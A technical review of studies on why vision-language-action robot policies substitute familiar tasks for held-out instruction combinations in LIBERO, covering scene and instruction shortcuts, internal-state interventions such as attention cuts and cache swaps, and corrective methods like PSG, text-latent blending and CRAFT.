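In one recorded attempt at "put the wine bottle on the stove", π0.5 grasped the bottle and set it on the rack, as in one of the demonstrated tasks. To see how common such substitutions are, Yang and colleagues checked which task, if any, each attempt completed first. The table gives percentages of all attempts at the five held-out pairs:

| Outcome | π0 | π0.5 | π0-FAST | GR00T N1.7 |
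|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instructed pair | 2.9 | 50.9 | 19.5 | 2.0 |
| A demonstrated task with the same object | 9.6 | 38.4 | 41.9 | 39.3 |
| A demonstrated task with the same destination | 48.8 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 25.5 |
| Another of the ten original tasks | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| None of these | 38.1 | 7.9 | 33.7 | 31.3 |

In 58% of π0-FAST's failures and 84% of π0.5's, the model completed a familiar task instead of the requested one. The other two models fell in between. The models also differ in which part of the instruction they got right. Adding the rows shows that π0.5 moved the right object in at least 89% of its attempts, but completed a requested or substituted task at the right destination in only 54%. For π0, the corresponding figures are 12% and 52%. Asked to put the wine bottle on the plate, π0 would typically have put the bowl there. In the demonstrations, only the bowl ever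 went to the plate or the stove, so either destination was enough to predict which object to pick up.

A policy that ignored the instruction would not produce these results. For each held-out instruction, at least half of the ten original tasks share neither its object nor its destination, yet such tasks make up less than 3% of any model's substitutions. All ten tasks also look alike before the robot moves, so the destination in the instruction must have influenced π0's choice when it reached for the bowl.

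Yang and colleagues say the failures are consistent with a scene shortcut but allow for other causes. Once the robot is holding the bottle, a scene shortcut could lead it to the rack. An instruction shortcut could do the same, because "put the wine bottle on the rack" differs from the request by only one word.

When given an empty instruction, π0.5 turned on the stove in one example and put the bowl on the plate in another. The scene alone can therefore trigger a complete familiar task, although two examples don't show how often this happens.

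The table leaves the proportion of incoherent failures uncertain because its "none" category includes more than failed grasps. If a model was asked to put the wine bottle on the stove but neatly put it on the plate, the attempt would also count as "none", because that pair is neither the requested one nor an original task. For three of the models, about a third of all attempts fall into this category.

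### When the scene already implies the task

Whether a model can afford to ignore its instruction depends on how many tasks share a scene. *LangForce* expresses this with the conditional mutual information between the instruction ℓ and the action a, given the image v:

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side measures how much information the instruction and the action share once the image is known. H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction after seeing the image. If ten equally common tasks share a scene, this uncertainty is log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits. If each scene has only one task, it is zero, and the demonstrations contain no evidence that the action should depend on the instruction.

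The same calculation applies partway through a LIBERO-Goal task, where the scene begins with ten possible tasks. Once the gripper holds the wine bottle, two equally common tasks remain, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. If it holds the cream cheese instead, only one task remains, so the uncertainty is zero.

The bound fits the results of the LIBERO models trained without instructions. These models did nearly as well as the full model wherever the scene implied the task, but succeeded on only 9.8% of attempts in LIBERO-Goal. On 24 tasks in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, a model without instructions averaged 44.6%, compared with 47.8% for one with them.

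These results show that a scene shortcut would work, but not that a model given the instruction uses it. On two more varied robot datasets, the model without instructions reached a prediction error of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the full model. The first error is over 60% higher, although *LangForce* calls the two comparable. In a simulator with different-looking scenes, the model without instructions almost never succeeded, while a model of the same general design with instructions had an average success rate of 55.2%. The instructions therefore mattered in the simulator, even though images alone allowed fairly accurate predictions in training.

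### 381 labelled attempts

Chen and colleagues altered instructions and scenes from all four LIBERO suites, ran π0.5 on 381 altered cases, and labelled what the robot did.

The robot carried out the original task in 52% of cases, another demonstrated task in 15%, and a mixture of familiar movements in 1%. These familiar behaviours total 69% after rounding. The robot did what the altered case required, or came close, in 27% of cases, and moved without a coherent plan in 4%. The two annotators agreed well on whether the behaviour was familiar (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.78 out of 1).

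How often the robot showed familiar behaviour depends heavily on which alterations the study included. Two kinds of alteration, moving the target by 10 cm and rewording its location, could leave the familiar behaviour valid. In the 291 cases without these alterations, the robot showed familiar behaviour 87% of the time and did what was required only 10% of the time.

Many of the cases are not held-out combinations. Some change the verb, for instance, or cut the instruction short. The closest ones change only an object or a destination in the instruction. Chen and colleagues' counts for these are:

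| Change to the instruction | Cases | Original task | Another familiar task | Followed the change | No coherent plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: new object | 33 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Goal: new destination | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Spatial: new object | 30 | 24 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Spatial: new destination | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long: one of two objects changed | 30 | 24 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Long: new destination | 30 | 29 | 1 (a mixture) | 0 | 0 |

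In 84% of these 174 attempts, the model shows familiar behaviour, and in 14% it follows the change. Only three attempts lack a coherent plan, so incoherence explains few of its failures.

In the Spatial and Long suites, where the scene usually implies the task, the robot nearly always carried on with the original task. In LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't imply the task, 21 of the 54 attempts switched to another demonstrated task. When several parts of a LIBERO-Goal instruction changed at once, 21 of 30 attempts did so. In these cases, the altered instruction clearly influenced the robot, but it performed a task it had practised instead of the one requested.

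GR00T N1.7 showed familiar behaviour in 73% of the same 381 cases, followed the change in 14%, and lacked a coherent plan in 13%. On the LIBERO-Goal cases, it lacked a coherent plan in 27.5%, close to the 31.3% that Yang and colleagues placed in their "none" category for this model. The corresponding figures for π0.5 are also close, at 5.0% and 7.9%. The two studies used different instructions, but the similar figures suggest that much of the "none" category consists of behaviour without a coherent plan.

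### LIBERO-PRO and the missing instructions

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the appearance or position of objects, the wording of instructions, the task itself, or the background. Models that had succeeded on over 90% of the standard tasks fell to 0% in some of these tests. In one demonstration, a robot followed nearly the same path after the researchers moved its target, removed it, replaced it with an unrelated object, or gave the model a meaningless instruction. They attribute the high scores on the standard tasks to rote memorisation.

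Chen and colleagues found an evaluation error that affected the tests with a changed task, which weakens part of this evidence. On these tests in LIBERO-Goal, Zhou and colleagues reported that π0.5 typically scored 2% per task. Chen and colleagues measured an average of 21.2% with the right instruction. It is unclear whether the meaningless instructions reached the model in the demonstration.

These are the corrected success rates for π0.5, in per cent:

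| Test | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks | 98.4 | 98.6 | 96.4 | 91.8 |
| Reworded instruction | 98.0 | 99.0 | 94.6 | 90.8 |
| New object appearance | 98.0 | 94.4 | 88.8 | 66.8 |
| Swapped object positions | 46.6 | 18.2 | 34.2 | 9.4 |
| Changed task | 53.0 | 11.0 | 21.2 | 17.0 |

The correction also matters for reworded instructions, because the original code never gave the models the new wording. With the correction, π0.5 handles rewording well, but it does much worse on the last two tests, where the familiar movement usually no longer completes the task. This supports a narrower claim than rote memorisation: the model tolerates many changes to its input but often fails when it needs to choose a different action.

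An average can also combine tasks on which a model nearly always succeeds with tasks on which it always fails. In Zhou and colleagues' test of new positions, π0.5 succeeded on 38% of LIBERO-Goal attempts overall. It succeeded 88% to 98% of the time on some tasks and never on others, perhaps because the familiar movement still worked after some rearrangements.

### Setting the instruction against the scene

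Chen and colleagues tested more directly how the robot uses its vision. In the Object suite, they swapped the target with another object while leaving the instruction unchanged. In 25 of 30 attempts, π0.5 still went to the target's usual place. When they moved the target by 10 cm without swapping it, π0.5 adjusted correctly in 25 of 30 attempts. When they did both, it reached for the wrong object in all nine attempts, but tracked that object to its shifted position. The robot was therefore using camera images to guide its hand, even though it had chosen the wrong target.

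This test doesn't show which shortcut led to the wrong choice, because each scene in the Object suite belongs to one task. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test that does. The robot must pick up one of two objects, which an instruction identifies either by position ("top" or "bottom") or by colour ("red" or "blue"). During training, "red" was paired with a downward movement, but in the test the red object was at the top. All the objects and positions had occurred in training, so the robot had practised the necessary movements.

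The table shows how often each model grasped the right object, in per cent. Guessing would give 50%.

| Instruction | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 | Being-H0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "top" | 65 | 100 | 100 |
| "bottom" | 50 | 100 | 30 |
| "red", now at the top | 70 | 5 | 95 |
| "blue", now at the bottom | 35 | 5 | 45 |

GR00T N1.6 chose the wrong colour almost every time, which it could only do by reading the colour word. It used an instruction shortcut, moving down for "red" even though the red object was now at the top. Being-H0.5 tended to take the upper object whatever the instruction, which is a scene shortcut. π0.5 was closer to chance and often stopped early. The researchers suggest that the word and the image prompted opposite movements that cancelled out, but they did not test this. Models trained on the same task can fail for different reasons, so evidence about one model's shortcut doesn't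 automatically apply to another.

### A new order of steps

The same benchmark includes a test with fast food. During training, the robot packed a burger and then fries, or a burger and then a drink. The test asked for fries and then a drink. Success rates in per cent were:

| Sequence | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 | Being-H0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burger, then fries (trained) | 60 | 75 | 65 |
| Burger, then drink (trained) | 45 | 40 | 40 |
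| Fries, then drink (new) | 5 | 15 | 0 |

The robots tended to begin with the burger, as in every training sequence. This error resembles a substitution, but the test is harder than a held-out combination in the sense used here. If the two goal attributes are the first and second items, "fries first" never occurred in training, because the robot had packed fries only after the burger, when the table already looked different. The test recombines familiar items only if one ignores their order. The failures therefore show a strong tendency to start with the burger, but they are weaker evidence about whether the models can recombine attributes that appeared in the right roles during training.

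One variation shows that models can use the scene to tell how far a task has progressed. Training always began with two burgers on the table, and the robot packed one before moving on to the fries. When the test began with a single burger, the models went straight to the fries, as though they had already packed one.

### Could the movement be too difficult?

A held-out pair can require an unfamiliar movement even when the robot has practised both parts of the pair. *Understanding and Mitigating the Video-Action Generalization Gap via Temporal Ratio* (2026) notes that in a related LIBERO test, the path from a known object to a known destination may be new. A robot that has carried the bowl to the stove may not have learned to carry a tall bottle there.

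Yang and colleagues' choice of pairs limits this problem, but a model might still lack a skill that another model has. Difficulty with movement could well explain many of the attempts in the "none" category. It is a less plausible explanation for attempts where the robot grasped the right object but placed it carefully somewhere else, or carried the wrong object to the right place.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW*, separate the two sources of failure with a simple identity. If B means reaching the right object or destination, and S means completing that stage of the task, then

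Pr(S) = Pr(B) × Pr(S | B)

Suppose a policy reaches the right place 30% of the time and succeeds in 90% of those cases. It succeeds 27% of the time overall, and guiding it to the right place could raise this to 90%. If the two figures were reversed, overall success would be the same, but perfect guidance would raise it to only 30%.

They tested five fine-tuned models on altered LIBERO tasks, with 200 attempts for each kind of change. Success rates in per cent were:

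| Model | Original tasks | New destination | Different trained object | Untrained object | Different scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 34.5 | 6.5 |
| π0 | 86.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 27.0 | 0.5 |
| π0.5 | 94.0 | 40.5 | 25.0 | 49.5 | 41.0 |
| X-VLA | 97.6 | 39.0 | 9.5 | 34.0 | 0.0 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 94.6 | 14.5 | 9.5 | 28.0 | 0.0 |

All five models did better with an untrained object than with a trained object in a new task. One possible reason is that the models had learned to associate each trained object with its training task, but had no such association for an untrained object. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate this effect.

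Zhang and colleagues then added a controller that moves the gripper close to the correct object or destination, in a position resembling the demonstrations, and returns control to the unchanged model. This raised success on altered tasks by up to 56.8 percentage points in simulation and 75.0 on a real robot. Such large gains suggest that the models already had the skill to finish the movement.

The test doesn't entirely rule out difficulty with movement, because besides correcting the destination, the added controller carries the gripper and any object it holds, limits the model's later movements, and sometimes lowers and releases the object. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the controller performing the unfamiliar part of the movement.

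### What the videos leave undecided

Neither shortcut alone explains all of the evidence. In LIBERO-Goal, π0 changed its choice of object with the instruction, which a policy that used only the scene could not have done. A policy that used only the nearest trained instruction would not have tracked an object to a new position, so some visual guidance must remain. Chen and colleagues' account allows for this, because in it the instruction selects a familiar behaviour and vision adjusts its execution. π0.5 also succeeded on half of its attempts at held-out pairs, so these shortcuts don't always determine what a policy does.

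A video of a single failure often fits more than one explanation. When π0.5 puts the wine bottle on the rack instead of the stove, it may have treated "stove" as "rack" from the start. It may have begun with the right destination and switched once the image of the bottle in the gripper became familiar. Or it may have kept the right destination throughout but made the only bottle-carrying movements it had learned. CRAFT's training method was designed to address the scene shortcut and ECT's the instruction shortcut, so the two groups disagree about which needs more attention.

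A more informative behavioural test would change the instruction after the robot has grasped the bottle but before it has moved towards any destination. If the robot then went to the rack when told "stove" or "plate", but to the cabinet when told "cabinet", it would still be using the instruction but treating untrained pairs as familiar ones. If it always went to the rack, the scene would be the more likely cause of its choice. The video still would not show whether the network no longer represented the word "stove" or represented it but failed to act on it, so researchers also block attention to the instruction or swap internal states between tasks.

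## Interventions on the internal states of robot models

When π0.5 takes the wine bottle to the rack instead of the stove, information about the requested destination may be missing from the part of the network that controls movement, present but unused, or used but overridden by a stronger tendency to go to the rack. Experimenters can test these explanations by changing the network's internal state while keeping the scene and instruction the same. If the destination information is missing or unused, trying to remove it should change nothing. If it is used but overridden, removing it should make correct placements less common, and removing the tendency to go to the rack should make them more common.

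In models such as π0.5, a vision-language network turns each image patch and each piece of the instruction into a vector, called a token, and updates these tokens layer by layer. A smaller network, the action expert, produces the next few movements. Its action tokens draw information from the image and instruction tokens through attention. Attention uses a cache of keys, which determine how much weight each token gets, and values, which hold the information it passes on. The arm receives information about the instruction only through this cache.

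### Reading the task from the network

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept LIBERO-Object scenes fixed and changed which visible object the instruction named. π0.5 still went for the original object in 86.5% of attempts and for the new one in 13.0%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 96.5% and 1.3%. The researchers then trained linear probes on the average of the instruction tokens. These simple classifiers, which compute weighted sums of the numbers in a network's state, identified the requested object almost perfectly before and after fine-tuning.

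Fine-tuning had therefore not erased the object's identity from these tokens. But the tokens come from an instruction that names the object, so a probe can recognise "ketchup" even if the network has not found the ketchup in the image. Jiang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning changed how these states were grouped in π0.5's middle layers, from mainly by requested object to mainly by scene. The researchers say that none of this establishes what causes the wrong choice.

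Chen and colleagues instead used the model's cache to try to identify the task that the robot actually carried out. They took 45 LIBERO-Goal attempts in which π0.5 had responded to an altered instruction by performing another demonstrated task. For each attempt, they computed the final-layer cache for the altered instruction and for each of the ten trained instructions, using the same image throughout. The trained instruction with the most similar cache matched the executed task in 34 of the 45 attempts, and the executed task was among the three most similar in 43. Random guessing would identify the task four or five times, and comparing only the wording of the instructions identified it 22 times, so the cache predicts the executed task better than word overlap does.

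This supports the idea that the network turns the new instruction into something close to a familiar one before the action expert receives it. It doesn't show that the cache has lost the requested pairing, because every candidate in the ranking was a trained task. A cache that still contained the new pairing would also have had a trained task as its nearest neighbour.

### Swapping in another task's state

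To test whether this state affects where the arm goes, Chen and colleagues replaced it each time π0.5 chose new movements. They kept a LIBERO-Object scene and its instruction but gave the action expert a cache computed from another task's first image and instruction. They tried all 50 ordered pairs of tasks in which the second task's object was also on the table, with four attempts per pair.

With the swapped cache, the gripper ended nearer the second task's object than the original task's object in 109 of 200 attempts. This never happened in the 200 control attempts, which kept the original task's cache. The robot completed its original task in every control attempt but never with the swapped cache. A similar swap in GR00T N1.7 sent the gripper nearer the second object in 121 of 200 attempts.

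However, neither model ever completed the second task. The swapped cache stayed fixed at that task's first image, so the action expert couldn't use the camera to follow the gripper's progress. The experiment shows that the state influences the direction of movement, but not that it contains a complete skill that works in the new scene.

The cache also carries visual information from the other task, and the arm may have been following that instead of the instruction. The results for individual pairs suggest that the objects' locations may also matter. With π0.5, the arm went to the second object in all four attempts for 25 pairs and in none for 21. In LIBERO-Object, each trained target stands in one of only two places, with five targets in each. If a swapped state directs the arm to a place, it cannot redirect the arm when both tasks use the same one. That applies to 40 of the 90 ordered pairs,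 or about 22 in every 50, which is close to the 21 pairs for which the swap never worked. Chen and colleagues do not test this explanation.

Two other experiments separate the effect of the instruction from that of the image. In the 45 LIBERO-Goal cases, the researchers kept the image fixed and swapped in the cache for each trained instruction during a single prediction. The resulting change in predicted movement was more similar to demonstrations of that instruction's task than to demonstrations of other tasks (average cosine similarity 0.44 against 0.18). The second experiment used recorded images from a real robot arm and swapped only part of the cache. Swapping the instruction part redirected the predicted movement in about three quarters of 48 pairs, compared with about a fifth for the image part. The instruction therefore has an effect of its own, although the robot did not carry out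 the predicted movements in either experiment.

### Scene and instruction shortcuts in six models

Before changing any model internally, *Seeing Is Not Reaching* separates the two shortcuts with a behavioural test on five LIBERO-Object scenes. Each scene stays the same, but the instruction names another object that is on the table. The researchers chose objects that were not in their usual training places, and whose training places differed from that of the scene's original target. A scene shortcut then leads to the original target's place, an instruction shortcut leads to the named object's training place, and a policy that finds the object in the image goes to neither. The table counts where the gripper first closed:

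| Model | Original target's place | Named object's training place | Named object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

The result for π0.5 seems to conflict with that of Jiang and colleagues, who found that it usually went for the scene's original object. Their test did not exclude cases where both objects had the same training place, and in those cases an instruction shortcut also leads to the original object. This probably explains only part of the difference, since their figure was high, at 86.5%.

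After an object had moved, attention from the tokens for its name to the image patches showing it was 6.4 times the image average in π0.5, but only 1.2 times in π0-FAST and 0.8 times in π0. This difference existed before the models were fine-tuned on LIBERO. π0.5 therefore seems to locate the object, though its arm usually goes elsewhere. But a high attention weight does not show that the information affects the movement.

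### Cutting two routes to the arm

In π0.5, information from the instruction can reach the action tokens in two ways. The action tokens can attend to the instruction directly, or they can attend to image tokens that have themselves attended to it. The information carried by the image tokens could include the named object's location. An attention cut blocks one route and leaves the other open by setting the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer.

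The researchers swapped the requested object with another, kept the instruction the same, and ran 200 attempts with each cut. If the swap put the requested object in the other of the suite's two training positions, they excluded a first close on it, because training alone might have led the arm there.

| Condition in π0.5 | Reached moved object | Went to its training place | Completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
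| No cut | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Image tokens can't read the instruction | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Action tokens can't read the instruction | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both cuts | 4 | 86 | 8 |

(Completed tasks can exceed reaches because the task count includes the cases left out of the reach count.)

Cutting the image route reduced the number of counted reaches to 0, so π0.5 uses what it learns about the object's current location. Cutting the direct route more than doubled the number of reaches. These results are expected if the correct information is present and used, but often overridden. The object's name mattered most on the image route, where blocking only the name also reduced reaches to 0.

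In the last row, both cuts kept the instruction from reaching the action tokens by either route, yet the gripper still went to the object's old place in 86 attempts. The instruction shortcut is therefore not the only problem, and the scene alone can apparently lead the gripper there.

With the direct route from the instruction blocked, π0.5 reached the right object in 199 of 200 attempts in the original scenes. Ordinary training does little to reduce the model's use of this route, because the object is always where the route directs the robot.

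The researchers also gave the two routes different instructions. In one test, the image tokens received the request for orange juice while the action tokens received the instruction for another object. The gripper went to that other object's training location in 16 of 50 attempts. It never went there when the action tokens received the orange-juice request or no instruction. When the image tokens received no instruction, the gripper went to the other object's training location in all 50 attempts. The direct route can therefore carry a specific remembered location.

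π0 responded differently. It went to the training place in 197 of 200 attempts with no cut and in 198 with the direct route cut, and neither cut alone produced a counted reach to the moved object. This fits its weak attention to the named object. π0 and π0.5 usually make the same visible mistake, but π0 seems to lack the location information that π0.5 has and overrides.

### Adjusting the two routes separately

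Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG) uses these cuts to correct π0.5's movements without retraining it. π0.5 starts with random noise and turns it into a sequence of movements A in ten small steps. At each step, the network predicts a velocity v, the direction in which to change A:

A_next = A + δv

where δ is the step size. PSG also computes the velocity with each route blocked, and subtracts to find what that route contributed:

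v_g = v − v(main-camera tokens can't read object names)

v_d = v − v(action tokens can't read the instruction)

It then replaces v with

ṽ = v + a·v_g − b·v_d

The researchers set a = 5 and b = 1, which strengthens the image route and removes the measured effect of the direct route. They apply the correction to the arm's motion but not to the gripper's opening and closing.

For example, let positive numbers point towards the training place and negative ones towards the moved object. Suppose the full network predicts v = 3, the network without the image route predicts 4, and the network without the direct route predicts 1. Then v_g = −1, v_d = 2 and

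ṽ = 3 + 5 × (−1) − 2 = −4

so the arm heads for the moved object instead. An older approach strengthens the effect of the whole instruction by comparing v with a prediction made without any instruction. If that prediction were 2, the instruction's total effect would be +1, and strengthening it would push the arm further towards the wrong place. When the researchers applied one such method, CAG, to π0.5, average reaching of moved objects fell slightly, from 62.6% to 61.1%.

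The gains from PSG were much larger for moved objects than for changed requests (all figures in per cent):

| Test of π0.5 | Reaching, before | Reaching, with PSG | Success, before | Success, with PSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved objects, Object suite | 22.0 | 52.6 | 16.6 | 40.8 |
| Moved objects, average of three suites | 62.6 | 76.5 | 31.7 | 44.7 |
| Changed requests, average of three suites | 44.6 | 50.4 | 29.6 | 34.3 |
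| Original LIBERO tasks | not measured | not measured | 96.7 | 95.2 |

The researchers chose a and b using some of the tasks and starting positions that also appear in the evaluation. In Object-suite attempts where neither the task nor the starting position had been used to choose a and b, the reaching rate still rose from 18.2% to 42.5% and the success rate from 13.9% to 28.2%.

Both parts of the correction help. In a separate set of 200 attempts, the unmodified model reached the object 42 times. The count rose to 75 when the researchers removed only the direct effect, to 89 when they strengthened only the image route, and to 105 when they did both.

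PSG can only amplify location information that the model already has. It raised the number of reaches for the milk from 0 to 46 in 50 attempts, but left the number at 0 for the BBQ sauce, whose name did not direct the model's attention to the right object. On π0, it produced 6 reaches in 500 attempts.

The tests with moved objects also involve no new pairing of object and destination, because the robot must take a familiar object from a new place to its usual destination. The tests with changed requests are closer to testing held-out combinations, and in those tests PSG raised success by less than five percentage points.

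### Blending two trained tasks

In *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, Li (2025) intervened on π0 to make it carry out untrained combinations, such as "put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet". The necessary parts appear in two trained tasks, putting the cream cheese in the bowl and putting the bowl on top of the cabinet.

Li ran π0 on 20 demonstrations of each trained task, recorded the internal states of the instruction tokens at every layer, and averaged them over all demonstrations and time steps to get a "text latent" T for each task. To test whether T encoded the task, Li replaced the instruction with blanks and added T to the network's internal states. On three LIBERO suites, success rates were between 16% and 28% with blanks alone, and between 81% and 94% with T added.

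For a new combination, Li keeps the new instruction and adds a changing mixture of two text latents to the states h of its tokens. The published formula simplifies to

h_new = h + (1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂),  α = i/λ

where i is the current time step, λ is roughly the length of an ordinary LIBERO attempt, and α stops at 1. At the start, the formula adds T₁ and subtracts T₂, which favours picking up the cream cheese. Halfway through, the added term is zero. By the end the signs have reversed, which favours going to the cabinet.

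Li tested this on libero-ood, a set of 20 tasks with ten attempts each. In every task, the robot has learned to reach both the place where it must grasp and the place where it must release, but no demonstration connects them. Success rates in per cent were:

| Method with π0 | Ten tasks based on LIBERO-Goal | Ten tasks based mainly on LIBERO-Spatial | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instruction only | 2 | 16 | 9 |
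| Blended text latents | 85 | 81 | 83 |
| First task's instruction, then the second's | 72 | 66 | 69 |
| Blended text latents, blank instruction | 33 | 18 | 25 |

The 20 tasks include the five held-out pairs that Yang and colleagues tested in LIBERO-Goal. On those five, blending raised π0's success from 1 of 50 attempts to 44 of 50. This is strong evidence that π0 can perform both parts of each of these tasks but doesn't select them in the right order when it receives the new instruction.

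Much of that selection comes from the intervention, because Li chose which two trained tasks to combine and when to switch between them. Switching from one trained instruction to the other halfway through, without changing the internal states, gave a 69% success rate. Replacing the new instruction with blanks lowered the success rate of blending from 83% to 25%, so π0 gets some useful information from the unfamiliar sentence, though not enough to complete the task unaided.

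π0 may be recombining movements to places rather than representations of objects. In one test, Li put orange juice where the wine bottle had stood in training and moved the bottle to another reachable spot. The robot picked up the orange juice when given the text latent and wording for picking up the wine bottle. The method succeeded 85% of the time on the four tasks with substituted objects like this. So blending "cream cheese" with "cabinet" may mean going to where the cream cheese usually is and then to where the cabinet usually is. This would work for a new pairing in a familiar layout, but would fail if the cream cheese were moved.

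### An experiment for held-out pairs

These interventions cover few kinds of model. Li's main results are only for π0, and the attention cuts were made in π0 and π0.5, which come from the same company and use the same vision-language backbone. Li also tried blending on π0-FAST, which began to move towards the new goals but often produced outputs that its decoder couldn't turn into actions. GR00T N1.7 adds a different design. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) swaps activations layer by layer in the action expert, but again uses π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. None of these studies intervenes on the internal states of OpenVLA-OFT or TurboVLA, the two models that followed the scene in every attempt.

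The test that gives the two routes separate instructions could be repeated on a held-out pair. With the wine bottle already in π0.5's gripper, an experimenter could give the image tokens the instruction "put the wine bottle on the stove" and the action tokens "put the wine bottle on the rack", then swap the two. If the bottle went to the destination in the action tokens' instruction both times, the direct route would be determining the destination. If it went to the rack both times, giving both routes the trained instruction for the cabinet would help show whether the robot was relying on the scene alone.

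## Experiments that change the training data or objective

Pathway-separated guidance and blended text latents correct a policy after training. Preventing the errors requires knowing why they can arise in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues attribute the instruction shortcut to the demonstrations, because two very different policies can fit them equally well.

### Looking up the instruction or reading the scene

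A grounded policy has the form

π_ground(a | s, ℓ) = π(a | g(s, r(ℓ)))

where r(ℓ) is what the instruction ℓ refers to, such as the red cube, and g finds it in the scene s. A lookup policy has the form

π_lookup(a | s, ℓ) = π(a | k(ℓ)),  k(ℓ) = argminⱼ d(f(ℓ), f(ℓⱼ))

where f turns an instruction into a vector, d measures the distance between two vectors, and k(ℓ), as before, is the nearest trained instruction.

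Suppose in every demonstration of "put the red cube in the box", the cube lies 10 cm to the left of the gripper. The grounded policy finds the cube and moves 10 cm left to reach it, while the lookup policy moves 10 cm left whenever it gets this instruction. Both have zero training error, so the demonstrations don't favour either. Adding a demonstration with the same instruction but the cube 10 cm to the right would separate them, because the instruction alone would no longer determine which way to move.

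The same holds for flow matching, the training method behind π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. It mixes random noise a₀ with a recorded movement a to get aₜ = (1 − t)a₀ + ta, and trains the network to predict the velocity a − a₀. The best possible prediction is the average

v*(aₜ, t | s, ℓ) = E[a − a₀ | aₜ, t, s, ℓ]

If the nearest trained instruction k(ℓ) almost determines a, then replacing s and ℓ with k(ℓ) hardly changes this average. This shows that a lookup could fit the data, but it doesn't show that the network learns one.

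If the argument is right, more demonstrations of the same kind should not help. Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 on 25%, 50% and 100% of the original LIBERO demonstrations. Success with swapped object positions barely changed in three suites and fell from 39.6% to 23.8% in the Object suite. Further reinforcement learning on the original tasks also changed success on swapped positions and altered tasks by at most four percentage points.

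The argument also applies with the scene and instruction swapped. After diagonal training, the policy can predict a movement to the blue plate from an image of the gripper holding the blue cube, without using the plate word in the instruction. A counterfactual pair can therefore target the scene shortcut by changing the instruction in a fixed scene, or the instruction shortcut by changing the scene under a fixed instruction.

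### Borrowing a movement from another demonstration

Yang and colleagues' training method, CRAFT, changes the instruction that goes with an image. For example, it might pair an image of the gripper holding the blue cube with the new instruction "blue cube on green plate". No recorded movement fits both the image and the instruction. The robot has placed a green cube on the green plate, but from a different position, so copying that movement would send the arm to the wrong place.

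CRAFT avoids this by splitting the action expert's input into two parts. "Skill" tokens are computed from the image and the instruction, and should encode what the robot has to do now, such as placing something on the green plate. "State" tokens are computed from the image alone. The action expert no longer receives the original image and instruction tokens, so the instruction can influence the arm only through the skill tokens.

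Training also requires a label for the current skill in every frame. The colours are given in the instruction, and the steps always come in the same order, so a vision-language model only has to mark when picking ends and placing begins.

A contrastive loss then makes skill codes interchangeable between demonstrations. For a training example i, CRAFT keeps the state code and the noisy movement but replaces the skill code with one from another example j. It scores the resulting velocity prediction v against the correct velocity uᵢ:

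s(i←j) = −‖v(i←j) − uᵢ‖² / σᵢ

where σᵢ adjusts for the size of the movement. One replacement, p, comes from another execution of the same skill, and three replacements, n, come from the same operation with a different colour. The loss is

L_skill = −log [ exp(s(i←p)/τ) / (exp(s(i←p)/τ) + Σₙ exp(s(i←n)/τ)) ]

with τ = 0.1. If the scaled error is 0.1 with the same skill's code and 0.3 with each of the other three, the fraction is about 0.71 and the loss 0.34. If all four errors are equal, the loss is 1.39. The network therefore gains by giving two executions of "place on green" similar codes and keeping "place on blue" distinct.

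The counterfactual losses use these codes to supervise the new instruction. CRAFT computes a skill code from the blue-cube image and "blue cube on green plate". It combines this code with the state code from a demonstration r in which the robot is placing the green cube on the green plate, and requires the correct movement for that demonstration:

L_change = ‖v(xᵣ, t; state from r, skill from the changed pair) − uᵣ‖²

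Here xᵣ is r's noisy movement. This loss doesn't update the action expert, so the error can fall only if the skill code comes to mean "place on green".

A second loss, L_preserve, applies when a new instruction leaves the current step unchanged. If the robot is reaching for the blue cube and only the word describing the plate changes, the original movement is still correct, so the loss uses it as the target.

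L_change trains the action expert with a green-plate skill code and a state code from the green cube's demonstration, but at test time the action expert must combine that skill code with a state in which the robot holds the blue cube. CRAFT thus reduces the problem to a new pairing of skill and state. It also includes the text of the held-out instructions in training, though never with a demonstration of the whole task.

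### Training on the diagonal

The first benchmark is the cube-and-plate table, with training on the diagonal. The second adds a button to press. It has two colours of each object, so the robot trains on all-red and all-blue and must complete the other six combinations. The table gives success on the held-out combinations in per cent:

| Training method | Cubes: π0.5 | π0 | GR00T N1.7 | With button: π0.5 | π0 | GR00T N1.7 |
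|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 8.4 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Small added matrices (LoRA) | 46.3 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 15.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Vision-language model frozen | 21.1 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| One skill at a time | 25.7 | 12.7 | 13.1 | 5.8 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| CRAFT | 84.2 | 64.3 | 72.1 | 62.6 | 40.7 | 31.9 |

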